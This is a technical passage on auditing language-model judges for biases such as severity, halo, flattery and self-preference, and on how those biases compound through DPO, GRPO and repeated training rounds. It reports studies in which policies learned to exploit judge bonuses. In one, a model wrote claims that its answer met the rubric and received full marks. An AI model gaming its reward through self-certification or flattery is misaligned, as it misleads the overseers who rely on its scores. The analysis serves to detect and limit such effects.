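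The human halo values had also risen sharply because the new fit included the judges, even though the human scores had not changed. A halo figure therefore means little unless it is compared with human figures from the same essays, criteria and fit. Sunkavalli considers the question open, and notes that the second check might never have happened if the first result had been less striking. An auditor can reasonably conclude that there is no good evidence that judge models have more halo than trained people. The judge models still have plenty of halo, though, and scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced it.

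### False patterns from noisy human scores

Sorting the anchor set by human score makes even a perfect judge look somewhat too harsh on good answers and too kind to bad ones. Sunkavalli's judges showed a stronger version of this pattern, averaging 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth.

Suppose essays have true qualities that average 500, with a standard deviation of 100, and human scores add random errors with the same standard deviation. If both follow a normal distribution, essays that people scored at 700 have an average true quality of only 600, because high scores tend to include positive errors, an effect called regression to the mean. A perfect judge gives these essays 600 on average and appears 100 points too harsh. Essays that people scored at 300 have an average true quality of 400, so the same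 judge appears 100 points too lenient.

The remedy is to sort the essays by one person's scores and compare the judge's scores with those of a second person, whose errors are independent. On the English essays, Sunkavalli found that the pattern remained for all eleven judges on two of the four sets, disappeared on one and typically reversed on the last. Some judges do treat strong and weak work differently, but the direction of the difference depends on the material.

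An auditor checking for flattery could easily make the same mistake. If the auditor picks out flattering answers with low human scores and finds that the judge scores them higher, part of the difference comes from error in the human scores, so even an unbiased judge would seem to favor flattery.

### What two other Rasch studies add

Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate social media comments for hate speech. All nine gave high ratings more readily than the median human rater, so they count as low in severity on the Rasch scale. Most of Sunkavalli's judges were more severe than people, so severity measured on one task is evidently a poor guide to severity on another.

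They also tested for biases that don't show up in a model's overall severity. There was a statistically significant difference in treatment in 82 of the 126 combinations of a model and the group a comment was about. All nine models labelled comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than their general severity would predict. Reversing the order of the questions nearly halved the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the higher of two neighbouring ratings, though the effect of question order was significant for only four of the models.

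Although the models agreed well with one another on whether comments called for violence, they used that question's five-point scale in a disordered way, so a comment did not always have to be more extreme to get a higher rating.

The other study, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), looked at which answers are hard to judge. It compared human ratings of 1,600 news summaries with ratings from 17 fairly small open-weight models. After estimating quality and severity, it measured how far the ratings deviated from the Rasch model's predictions. The human and model estimates of quality correlated at .37, but the two groups' deviations correlated at only .15. With expert raters and larger models, the quality correlation rose to .69, while the correlation between deviations was close to zero.

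The models' ratings were especially erratic on whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, while people's were more erratic on coherence. An audit should therefore report each criterion separately, because a judge with a respectable overall correlation may be weakest at checking facts, where a pleasant tone could also do the most harm.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

None of these statistics isolates a bonus for flattery. To isolate it, the auditor needs to change only the flattery in an answer.

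Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built pairs of this kind for 12 biases in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They started with pairs in which people had marked one answer as better. For style biases, a language model rewrote the worse answer to add a feature, such as flattery or extra length, and removed that feature from the better one. A stronger model then compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers dropped any pair whose better answer no longer won. This left 295 pairs for sycophancy and 291 for length. For position bias, they only swapped the order of the answers.

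Their main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the change:

| Feature favoured | General models prompted to judge | Models fine-tuned to write judgments | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11–66% | 24–74% | 13–38% |
| Attractive formatting | 12–42% | 36–62% | 20–50% |
| Sycophancy | 8–40% | 30–50% | 11–21% |
| Position | 8–53% | 15–32% | not applicable |

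Reward models score one answer at a time, so they have no position bias in this sense. Training a model specifically to judge did not make it less prone to bias. Accuracy on the original pairs did not ensure low bias either. Two of the reward models were right on 83% of those pairs, but one changed its correct verdicts twice as often as the other.

These percentages overstate the bias of a judge whose verdicts sometimes change at random, so the auditor should also count verdicts that change from wrong to right. Across all the biases, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, which is clear evidence of bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so much of its apparent bias may be random variation.

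The percentage of verdicts that change also depends on how far apart the two answers were to begin with, so it doesn't give the half-point bonus in the running example. To estimate the bonus, the auditor can take pairs of answers that people rated about equally, pick one answer from each pair at random, and add flattery to it without changing the advice. Before the change, the picked answers should win about half the time. If they win 62% afterwards, the bonus is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. The 95% interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.69 with 400 pairs, but from about 0.09 to 0.89 with 100, which is too wide to be much use.

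Comparing two different answers, one of them flattering, measures the effect of flattery against the ordinary differences between answers that will occur in training. Comparing an answer with a flattering copy of itself would be simpler, but it can exaggerate the effect because the two are otherwise identical, so a tiny preference for flattery could decide every comparison.

Where suitable data already exist, the auditor can instead add terms for features to the Bradley-Terry model. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) does this for MT-Bench, a public set of comparisons. Its estimates include a bonus of 0.165 log-odds for the second position and 0.411 for answers from models made by the GPT-4 judge's own provider. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the favoured one would win 54% and 60% of the time, respectively. This approach takes few resources, but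 a real quality difference that the model leaves out can look like a bias.

### Current estimates for length, position and agreement

Estimates of length bias differ widely. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, and suggest that length bias has shrunk greatly since 2023. But *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, reports that when people called two answers equal and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. The figure was 53.6% for Yoruba and 79.4% for Spanish.

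The *PRIMEAPE* figure is more relevant to an audit because it concerns answers that people thought were equally good. In ordinary pairs, length varies along with many other things, so a judge could favor length and still show a correlation near zero if the longer answers were also slightly worse. Norman and colleagues caution that they used only one prompt and one measure of length. Their result isn't enough reason for a developer to skip the length test.

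Position bias depends heavily on the judge and the task, and even its direction varies. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the first answer on average for every criterion. Norman and colleagues found almost no position bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro and a bias of only 4 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries, the model's verdict depended on the order in 908 cases, and in 794 of those it chose the second summary. Even newer models can be inconsistent when judging long answers. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset when the order changed.

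Agreement bias requires its own test, because a judge may ignore compliments but still reward an answer for endorsing the user's mistake. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured this in five reward models by adding a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions. Among the questions they had originally got right, the models switched to the user's answer in 22% to 55% of cases on one set of general-knowledge questions and 25% to 87% on a set of school mathematics problems. For questions of taste, the auditor can keep the text fixed and change only whether the user claims to like it, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) does to measure sycophancy.

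Written instructions against sycophancy may not stop a judge from favoring it. *From Constitutions to Control* also describes a reward model fitted to the choices of a Gemma model that was following written principles. The principles explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the reward model still gave it a positive weight.

### Separating self-preference from quality

If a judge picks its own answers 60% of the time, it may be biased or it may write better answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the log-odds of a judge choosing its own answer as

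quality gap + self-preference bonus

and remove the quality gap by subtracting the win rate that a panel of three other strong models gives the same answers. In one matchup, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, which looks like mild favouritism. The panel chose them 54.5% of the time, so the judge had, if anything, been hard on itself. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a far smaller model, exceeded the panel's figure by 41.7 percentage points.

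This subtraction can still mislead. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that studies often count a judge's votes for its own wrong answers as self-preference. But those questions are difficult for the judge, and it might vote for another model's wrong answer too. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured the difference in the judge's votes.

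On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B had given its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, but only 0.3 percentage points of this remained after the comparison. For Qwen2.5 72B, 19.3 of 62.0 points remained. Across all the experiments, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the older method remained. Self-preference exists, but much of the earlier evidence for it reflected poor judging.

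In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured self-preference on open-ended tasks by pairing answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when both came from other models. Among 20 judges, the difference ranged from +31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to pick other models' answers over its own. The method's main weakness is that models also supplied the quality scores, so any preference they share counts as quality.

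When judges give scores instead of choosing between answers, a judge's harshness can hide its self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the scores that different judges gave the same answers in a medical test. One GPT judge, Terra, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges did, because it scored all answers harshly. Yet it ranked its own answer above 93.7% of the competitors. Comparing ranks instead of scores removes the effect of harshness, and by that measure every judge in the test favoured itself to some degree.

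The sources disagree about how common self-preference is, and judges can differ in whether they overrate or underrate their own outputs. Most of the judges tested date from spring 2026 or earlier. The published figures can help a developer decide what to test, but they can't replace testing the judge the developer plans to use.

### A specimen audit

The table below gives invented results for the judge in the running example. The anchor set has 300 answers, each with two independent human scores out of 5, and the judge scored every answer three times. Each feature test used 400 pairs, shown in both orders.

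An audit can help predict which way training will shift the policy's behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a reward model's bias towards agreement, measured before training, predicted the direction of the shift. The size of the shift also depends on the training settings and on how often the feature appears in the policy's answers.

| Measurement | Result | What the developer may conclude |
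|---|---|---|
| Version and prompt | Both recorded | The results apply to this combination only. |
| Severity | 0.3 points below the human average | Don't mix these scores with another judge's. Pairs scored entirely by this judge are unaffected. |
| Correlation with one human's scores | .52, against .65 for the second human | The judge ranks answers usefully, but less well than a person. It may still have any of the biases below. |
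| Consistency over three scorings | .92 | Extra calls would add little. This is not evidence of accuracy. |
| Halo between helpfulness and accuracy | .25, against .30 for people in the same fit | There is no sign of more halo than in human raters, but the two scores are not independent evidence. |
| Position | First answer wins 57% | Show every pair in both orders during training. |
| Length | Longer answer wins 52%, give or take 5 points | There is no clear length bias, but a bonus of up to about 0.3 log-odds remains possible. |
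| Self-preference | Own answers win 58%, matched answers by other models 56%, with a margin of 7 points on the difference | The test is inconclusive. Use more pairs before letting this model judge its own answers. |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | Judge abandons 12% of its correct verdicts and corrects 3% of its wrong ones | The judge gives some weight to the user's opinion. Test this separately from tone in later rounds. |
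| Flattering tone | Flattering answer wins 62%, a bonus of 0.49 log-odds (0.29 to 0.69) | Expect training to increase flattery. Use 0.5 as the starting estimate for calculating how fast, and repeat the calculation with 0.3 and 0.7. |

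## Which judge biases reach the training signal

The judge in the specimen audit scores 0.3 points below people and overrates flattering answers by about half a point. In ordinary preference training, its harshness has no effect on the policy, but its taste for flattery does. To see why, write its score for an answer as a sum:

score = quality − severity + feature bias + noise

Severity is the same for every answer the judge scores, while feature bias adds a bonus only to answers with a particular feature. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same sum for judge models, but without a separate term for severity. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors in human labels similarly and adds a term for items that are hard to label.

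### Why constant severity cancels

If one judge scores two answers to the same prompt, the difference between the scores is

quality gap + feature-bias gap + noise gap

A judge's severity lowers both answers' scores equally, so it doesn't change which one wins. The same is true of any other bias that affects all answers to a prompt equally, such as a dislike of the topic. Reward models and DPO learn only from which answer won, so these biases don't reach the training signal.

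GRPO subtracts the group's average instead. Suppose four answers all deserve 4.0 and one of them is flattering. The judge's severity lowers every score by 0.3, and its flattery bonus adds 0.5 to the flattering answer. The scores are 4.2, 3.7, 3.7 and 3.7, with an average of 3.825, so the flattering answer gets +0.375 and the others get −0.125. Raising the severity to 1.3 lowers every score by a point and leaves these differences unchanged. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the general form, in which GRPO uses an answer's true gap from the group's average plus the judge's error on that answer relative to its average error in the group.

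Adding a constant to every answer's score also leaves the solution to the penalised objective unchanged. The solution weights each answer by e^(score/β), so the constant multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking by the growing gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's. Its argument that a fixed bias in either judge can neither create nor remove that growth holds for severity, but not for a fixed bonus for flattery. That bonus adds more to the average score as flattery becomes more common, which widens the gap.

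### When a feature bonus gets through

A feature bonus cancels only if all the answers to a prompt have the feature or none do. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives an exact expression for how much the ideal policy changes on one prompt. With β as defined here (the paper uses it for the inverse), the change in the share of answers with the feature is

p(1 − p) × (W₁ − W₀) / W

Here p is the share of answers with the feature before training, W₁ is the average of e^(score/β) among answers with the feature, W₀ is the average among answers without it, and W is the average over all answers.

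The factor p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are flattering, is 0.16 when p is 20% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. It is zero if the policy never produces a flattering answer, because the judge then has no flattery to reward.

The other factor depends on the whole score, including quality. Under gentle training (a large β), flattery spreads if flattering answers have the higher average score. If they were 0.7 points worse in quality, a bonus of 0.5 would not be enough. Under a small β, the highest scores dominate e^(score/β), so a few flattering answers with very high scores can make flattery more common even if flattering answers score lower on average.

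Wang, Hao and colleagues tested this by adding known biases to a judge. They trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. In each run, a second judge added 0.5 to the score whenever it found one chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular word. That is a large bonus, since they counted any unmodified score above 0.5 as a success.

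The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The other two, which rewarded blessing phrases in instruction tasks and a special format in health answers, showed no effect. The researchers suggest that these features were too rare for the policy to discover, which fits the p(1 − p) factor, but they did not test this explanation separately. Among the six, exploitation started later when the feature tended to occur in worse answers. On the instruction tasks, it began at about step 116 for the favoured words, which occurred slightly more often in successful answers, and at about step 478 for self-praise, which occurred more often in failed ones.

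### Where severity comes back

Severity matters again when a developer compares a score with a fixed number, or with a score from another rater.

Some developers fine-tune only on answers that score above a cut-off. Sunkavalli applied a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 to the Portuguese essays. For 56% of all the essays, people gave a passing score but Amazon's Nova Lite, a harsh judge, gave a failing one. Correcting the judge's scores for its average severity, estimated from 100 essays, reduced this share to 10%, but the judge then passed another 16% that people had failed.

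A strict cut-off can also strengthen a feature bias. Suppose quality averages 3.5 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the cut-off is 4.0, and judges add half a point to the 20% of answers that are flattering. A judge of average severity keeps 50% of the flattering answers and 16% of the plain ones, so 44% of the kept answers are flattering. A judge that scores every answer half a point lower keeps 16% of the flattering answers and 2.3% of the plain ones, and the flattering share rises to 64%. Without the flattery bonus, the share would be 20% for both judges.

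Severity can also reverse a preference pair if different raters score the two answers. For example, answer A deserves 4.0 and answer B deserves 3.5. If a harsh rater subtracts 0.4 from A and a lenient rater adds 0.4 to B, A scores 3.6 and B scores 3.9.

| Who scores the answers | A | B | Marked as better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh rater scores both | 3.6 | 3.1 | A |
| Lenient rater scores both | 4.4 | 3.9 | A |
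| Lenient rater scores A, harsh rater scores B | 4.4 | 3.1 | A |
| Harsh rater scores A, lenient rater scores B | 3.6 | 3.9 | B |

The label is wrong whenever the worse answer gets the more lenient rater and the difference in severity between the raters exceeds the difference in quality between the answers. If the developer assigns raters at random, these mistakes favour flattering and plain answers equally often, so they are noise. But if the lenient rater receives more of the flattering answers, the difference in severity has the same effect as a bonus for flattery.

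This can easily happen when a developer pools scores from several rounds. Suppose an old version of the judge scored the previous policy's answers, and a new, more lenient version scores the current policy's. The current answers then tend to win, so training reinforces whatever has changed since the last round, including any increase in flattery. A harsher new version has the opposite effect. Neither effect occurs if the same version scores every answer to a given prompt.

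Changing the judge's prompt has a similar effect. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models classify 600 answers as accurate or inaccurate. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. These choices rarely affected how often the judges were right.

The remaining exception is severity that varies with quality, which Sunkavalli's more careful check confirmed on two of four essay sets. Suppose a judge underrates good answers and overrates bad ones, so that its scores rise by only half a point for each point of quality. It compares a plain answer with a flattering one that is worse by 0.8 but gets a bonus of 0.5 for flattery. On an undistorted scale, the plain answer would win by 0.3. This judge shrinks the 0.8 lead to 0.4, so the flattering answer wins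 by 0.1. Subtracting the judge's average severity doesn't help, because it already cancels when two answers are compared.

### Halo multiplies a style bonus

Rubrics seem to offer some protection, because style is only one criterion among several. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' *OPD Before RL* (2026), for example, a judge model marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, minus any penalties, divided by the total positive weight.

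If a rubric averages five equally weighted criteria (accuracy, completeness, relevance, clarity and tone), a judge that adds half a point for flattery under tone alone raises the average by 0.1. If a halo effect spreads the same bonus to all five criteria, the average rises by 0.5. Flattery then raises the policy's accuracy score even though its answers are no more accurate.

Halo also reduces the benefit of averaging. If the errors on any two criteria have a correlation of ρ, averaging five criteria reduces the error variance only as much as averaging 5/(1 + 4ρ) independent ones would. That number is 5 with no correlation and 1.1 with a correlation of 0.9. Sunkavalli's average halo of .26 on the Portuguese essays would give about 2.5, if we treat it as a correlation between errors. So the collapse into a single criterion is the extreme case, and a typical judge is probably somewhere between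 that and five independent criteria.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that extra criteria amplify judge biases because criteria can then interfere with one another in more ways. The arithmetic here supports the weaker claim that adding criteria dilutes a bonus confined to one criterion but not a bonus that applies to all of them.

Wang, Shi and colleagues describe a case in which one feature earned credit throughout a rubric. They fine-tuned a model on another model's answers to science questions, then trained it against a rubric judge that marked all the criteria in one call. After 600 steps, a keyword search found remarks about the answer's own correctness, structure or compliance with the rubric in 75.2% of the model's answers. In one answer to a physics problem, the model described the derivation that the answer was supposed to contain,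 claimed that the answer met the criteria, and received full marks. The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote evidence, and the average score for all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. They did not measure halo, and the judge may have accepted the claims separately for each criterion, but the effect on the reward would be the same.

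*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly uses a separate call to judge each criterion, a method that reduced halo in Sunkavalli's audit. Giving the judge a better rubric may not be enough. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics that a stronger gold judge had written for each prompt. The smaller judge's agreement with the gold judge rose from 0.88 to 0.90, but policies trained against the smaller judge still scored high with it and poorly with the gold judge.

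### Near-ties

A small scoring bonus changes more of a judge's choices when the answers are close in quality. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 points for flattery, and the quality gaps between flattering and plain answers average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The flattering answer then wins 54% of the time. It wins 69% of the time if the standard deviation is 0.2, and 98% if it is 0.05. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) makes the same point about the judge models it tested, which were more vulnerable to bias on a dataset where the answers were closer in quality.

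Scores can bunch together because the judge avoids the ends of the scale, or because the policy has reached the top of it. Liu and colleagues used judges that gave scores from 0 to 9, and most policies eventually received about 9. To get finer distinctions, the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. Averaging is sensible early in training, but near the top of the scale, a gap between 8.97 and 8.95 could easily come from style. In the science experiment with self-certifying answers, all eight answers received full rubric credit in 41.2% of the groups, so only other terms, such as a length penalty, could separate those answers.

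Standard GRPO makes this worse because it divides each answer's gap from the average by the group's standard deviation. In the earlier group of four equally good answers, this division raises the flattering answer's value from +0.375 to +1.73, and the result would be the same if the bonus were 0.02 instead of 0.5. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers, the result depends only on which score was higher. Real groups also contain noise, which the division magnifies too.

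*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores, using a reward model as the judge. The win rate on a creative writing benchmark rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. The researchers attribute the gain to no longer amplifying random errors in tightly clustered scores. They did not test for systematic bias, and GPT-4o judged the benchmark, so some of the gain could reflect GPT-4o's own biases.

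According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO omits the division, while another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which all the scores are equal. Discarding exact ties does not help if a tiny style bonus has broken the tie.

### Biases that human raters share

Agreement checks cannot reveal a bias that all raters share. If two raters choose at random between a flattering answer and an equally good plain one, they agree 50% of the time. If each has a 62% chance of choosing the flattering answer, they agree 53% of the time, so the shared bias makes the labels look slightly more reliable.

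Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this reasoning to a bias that might come from working conditions. They suggest that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If this affects a fraction f of the labels and raises the probability of choosing the supportive answer by δ in those labels, the average probability across all labels rises by f × δ, however many labels the developer collects.

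In one example, strained raters provide 20% of the labels and the shift is 15 percentage points. The probability of preferring the supportive answer, when the two answers are otherwise equal, rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the log-odds. At β = 0.1, this small increase would make the ideal policy's odds of giving the supportive answer 3.3 times as high.

Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also make correlated judgments. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average less precise but does not change the expected bias. Testing a reward model on held-out labels from the same raters won't detect the bias, because a model that has learned it will predict those labels well.

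Nobody has measured this effect in preference data. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and the values of f and δ are illustrative. The hypothesis would be weaker if preferences stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions. The most direct test would check whether a rater's preferences shift with exposure to distressing material, but it needs records that only the companies and their contractors hold. The arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share, whatever its cause.

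### Effects by training method

| Effect | Training method | Does it reach the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant severity of one judge | Preference pairs, GRPO or the penalised objective | No. |
| Constant severity of one judge | Keeping answers above a fixed cut-off | Yes. It changes which answers remain and can strengthen a feature bias. |
| Difference in severity between raters | Pairs with one answer scored by each | Yes, as noise if assignment is random and as bias if it follows a feature. |
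| Change in severity between judge versions | Pairs or groups that mix versions | Yes. It credits or penalises whatever changed in the answers between versions. |
| Severity that varies with quality | Preference pairs or GRPO | Yes, if it shrinks quality gaps enough for a feature bonus to outweigh them. |
| Feature bonus | All of these methods | Yes, if answers to the same prompt differ in the feature and quality doesn't outweigh the bonus. |
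| Halo | Rubric rewards | Yes. A style bonus can count under every criterion. |
| Scores bunched together | Preference pairs, or GRPO with division by the standard deviation | Yes. A tiny bonus can have the effect of a large one. |
| Scores bunched together | GRPO without that division | A tiny bonus still gets through, but its effect stays small. |
| Bias shared by human raters | Reward models or DPO | Yes, and checks of agreement will not reveal it. |
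| Noise | All of these methods | It slows learning but mostly averages out. |

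## Calculating how a bias grows from round to round

The judge in the running example gives flattering answers an extra half point, and every training method covered so far passes that bonus on to the policy. If we assume that each round of training fully solves its objective, we can calculate the share of flattering answers after any number of rounds with a few lines of algebra. Real training doesn't fully solve its objective, so the results are a baseline for comparison with real runs, not a forecast.

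### One round

The exact solution to the penalised objective multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(score/β). It then divides by W, the average of e^(score/β) over the reference model's answers, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof, which uses β for the inverse of the penalty here. Substitute the definition of the distance into the objective and rearrange, and the value of any policy comes out as

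β × log W − β × (that policy's distance from the solution)

The first term is the same for every policy. The distance is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy is the solution, so no other policy does as well. The second term also measures how much worse the policy does than the solution if training stops early.

Now compare two answers, A and B. W cancels when we divide one probability by the other, which leaves

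new log-odds of A over B = old log-odds + (score of A − score of B) / β

The same rule applies to flattering answers as a group if flattering and plain answers have the same spread of quality. One round then adds 0.5/β to the log-odds of flattery. With β at about 0.71, it adds 0.7, which doubles the odds. The policy starts with one flattering answer for every four plain ones (20%) and ends the round with one for every two (33%).

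That β is much larger than the 0.1 used for Llama 3. At 0.1 the ideal step would be 5, and a single round would take flattery from 20% to 97%. Real runs usually stop long before that point, so 0.7 is better understood as the step a round actually produces, whatever the developer set β to.

### Resetting the reference model

If the latest policy becomes the reference model for the next round, as is usual in iterated DPO, the second round multiplies the first round's probabilities by e^(score/β) again, and so on. After T rounds with the same judge, an answer's probability is proportional to

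original probability × e^(T × score/β)

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove this and note that one round with a penalty of β/T would give the same policy. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. A large β limits the change in each round but not the total change over repeated rounds.

On the log-odds scale, a constant bonus adds an equal step every round:

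log-odds after T rounds = starting log-odds + T × bonus/β

In the running example, the share of flattering answers rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89% over five rounds. The judge stays the same throughout, although the increases vary between 9 and 17 percentage points. If flattery had started at 1%, it would have reached only 2%, 4% and 7% in the first three rounds, then passed 50% in the seventh. Someone tracking percentages could easily decide after two rounds that the bias was harmless. In both cases, the log-odds rise by the same 0.7 every round, starting with the first.

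The specimen audit estimated the bonus at 0.49, with a range from 0.29 to 0.69. Repeating the calculation with the same β and a bonus of 0.3 gives a share of 47% after three rounds and 67% after five. A bonus of 0.7 gives 83% and 97%. So an audit of 400 pairs is enough to show that flattery will spread, but leaves a lot of doubt about how fast.

Shu and colleagues developed their theorem for a desirable trait, the correctness of answers to mathematics and coding problems. If correct answers are rare at first but score higher, they become common over repeated rounds, following the same S-shaped curve. The algebra holds whether or not the judge's scores are justified.

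They also show that, as the policy moves along this path, the judge's average score rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores. A variance can't be negative, so the average never falls. A developer can therefore tell from rising scores that the optimisation works, but not whether the answers are getting better.

### Keeping the original reference model

Suppose the developer instead measures the penalty from the original model in every round. Each round then has the same target, the original probabilities multiplied by e^(score/β) once. The first round raises flattery from 20% to 33%, and later rounds keep it at 33%.

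*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows why growth stops when the reference is fixed. A penalty pulls the log-odds back towards the reference with a force of β times their distance from it, while the judge's bonus pushes them away with a constant force of 0.5. The two forces balance when β × distance = 0.5, which at β = 0.71 is a distance of 0.7. Resetting the reference to the current model returns the distance to zero, so the bonus is again unopposed. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) draws the same contrast for image generators, where repeated updates to the reference can make the reward's effect accumulate.

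What matters, then, is the number of resets, not the number of rounds. If the developer resets the reference only after every second round, six rounds produce three steps. A moving average of past versions falls in between. If the reference moves a tenth of the way towards the latest policy each round, measured in log-odds, the bias eventually grows by a tenth of a step per round. That is slow, but it has no ceiling. (Developers usually average the models' weights instead, which only approximates this.)

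A fixed starting point is not the same as a fixed reference. Some developers restart each round from the original weights and fine-tune on answers from the latest policy. Without a penalty, restarting protects them much less than it seems to, because the new training data carry the accumulated changes. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B this way for ten generations. Each generation started from the same base model and was trained on 50,000 passages generated by the previous one. The models still drifted, even in the runs with no judge or filter.

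The drift also sometimes reversed direction. One measure of how systematically sentence structure matched meaning rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Guo and colleagues contrast this with earlier theory by Ren and colleagues, in which repeated self-training steadily strengthens a model's existing biases. A constant judge and an ideal learner produce a straight line in log-odds, but a real property may not follow it.

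### A judge whose bias changes

The calculation so far assumes the judge's bonus stays the same in every round. The bonus might change if developers retrain the judge between rounds or if the policy grades its own answers.

Suppose the bonus grows by 30% a round, a figure invented to show how much the assumption matters. The steps are then 0.7, 0.91 and 1.18, which add up to 2.79 instead of 2.1. After three rounds, 80% of answers are flattering instead of 67%.

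| Rounds completed | Original reference, constant judge | Reset reference, constant judge | Reset reference, judge's bonus grows 30% a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 56% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 80% |
| 4 | 33% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 33% | 89% | 99% |

The first round is identical in all three columns, so a one-round experiment can't distinguish them. Even in the second round, the results for a constant judge and a worsening one differ by only 6 percentage points. The change in the worsening judge may be easier to see. Its bonus rises from 0.5 in the first round to 0.85 in the third, so when two answers are equally good, it picks the flattering one 62% of the time in the first round and 70% in the third.

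If the bonus instead shrinks by 30% each round, the steps add up to no more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, however many rounds the developer runs. Flattery then levels off at 72%.

### A test of the reset formula

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equivalence between resets and a weaker penalty, and tests it by training Pythia 1B, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts. One reward model was the training judge, and another was the gold judge, a stand-in for the true preference. One run reset the reference every 200 training steps with β at 0.3, while the other kept the original reference with β at 0.06. After five resets, the two runs should have produced similar models.

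They roughly did by the training judge's scores, but the run with resets was clearly better by the gold judge's. In a wider comparison, the gold judge preferred the summaries of the model trained with resets to the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the model trained with the best fixed penalty. Lowering β in stages to imitate the resets helped but didn't close the gap.

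Ackermann and colleagues think that the path the policy takes during training matters. When training continues long enough after each reset, the policy settles in regions where small changes to its weights barely change the score, and reward models tend to be more accurate there. The formula describes only the end point of training and assumes that the policy reaches it exactly.

This result makes it harder to conclude from the algebra that resets are bad, but the advantage of resets was not general. It disappeared with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which had the highest win rates of the four summarising models. It was also absent or small when the researchers used DPO, and on a broader set of instructions a fixed penalty did better than resets at two of three model sizes. The researchers also did not track any particular bias, such as a bias toward length or flattery. The experiment therefore supports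 the formula as a rough guide to the training judge's score, but it does not show whether a specific, consistent bias would grow by the same amount each round.

### How random errors add up

Random errors also accumulate, but more slowly, because they partly cancel. If each round adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 to the log-odds, the total after T rounds has a standard deviation of √T. A bias of 0.2 a round adds up to 0.2 × T.

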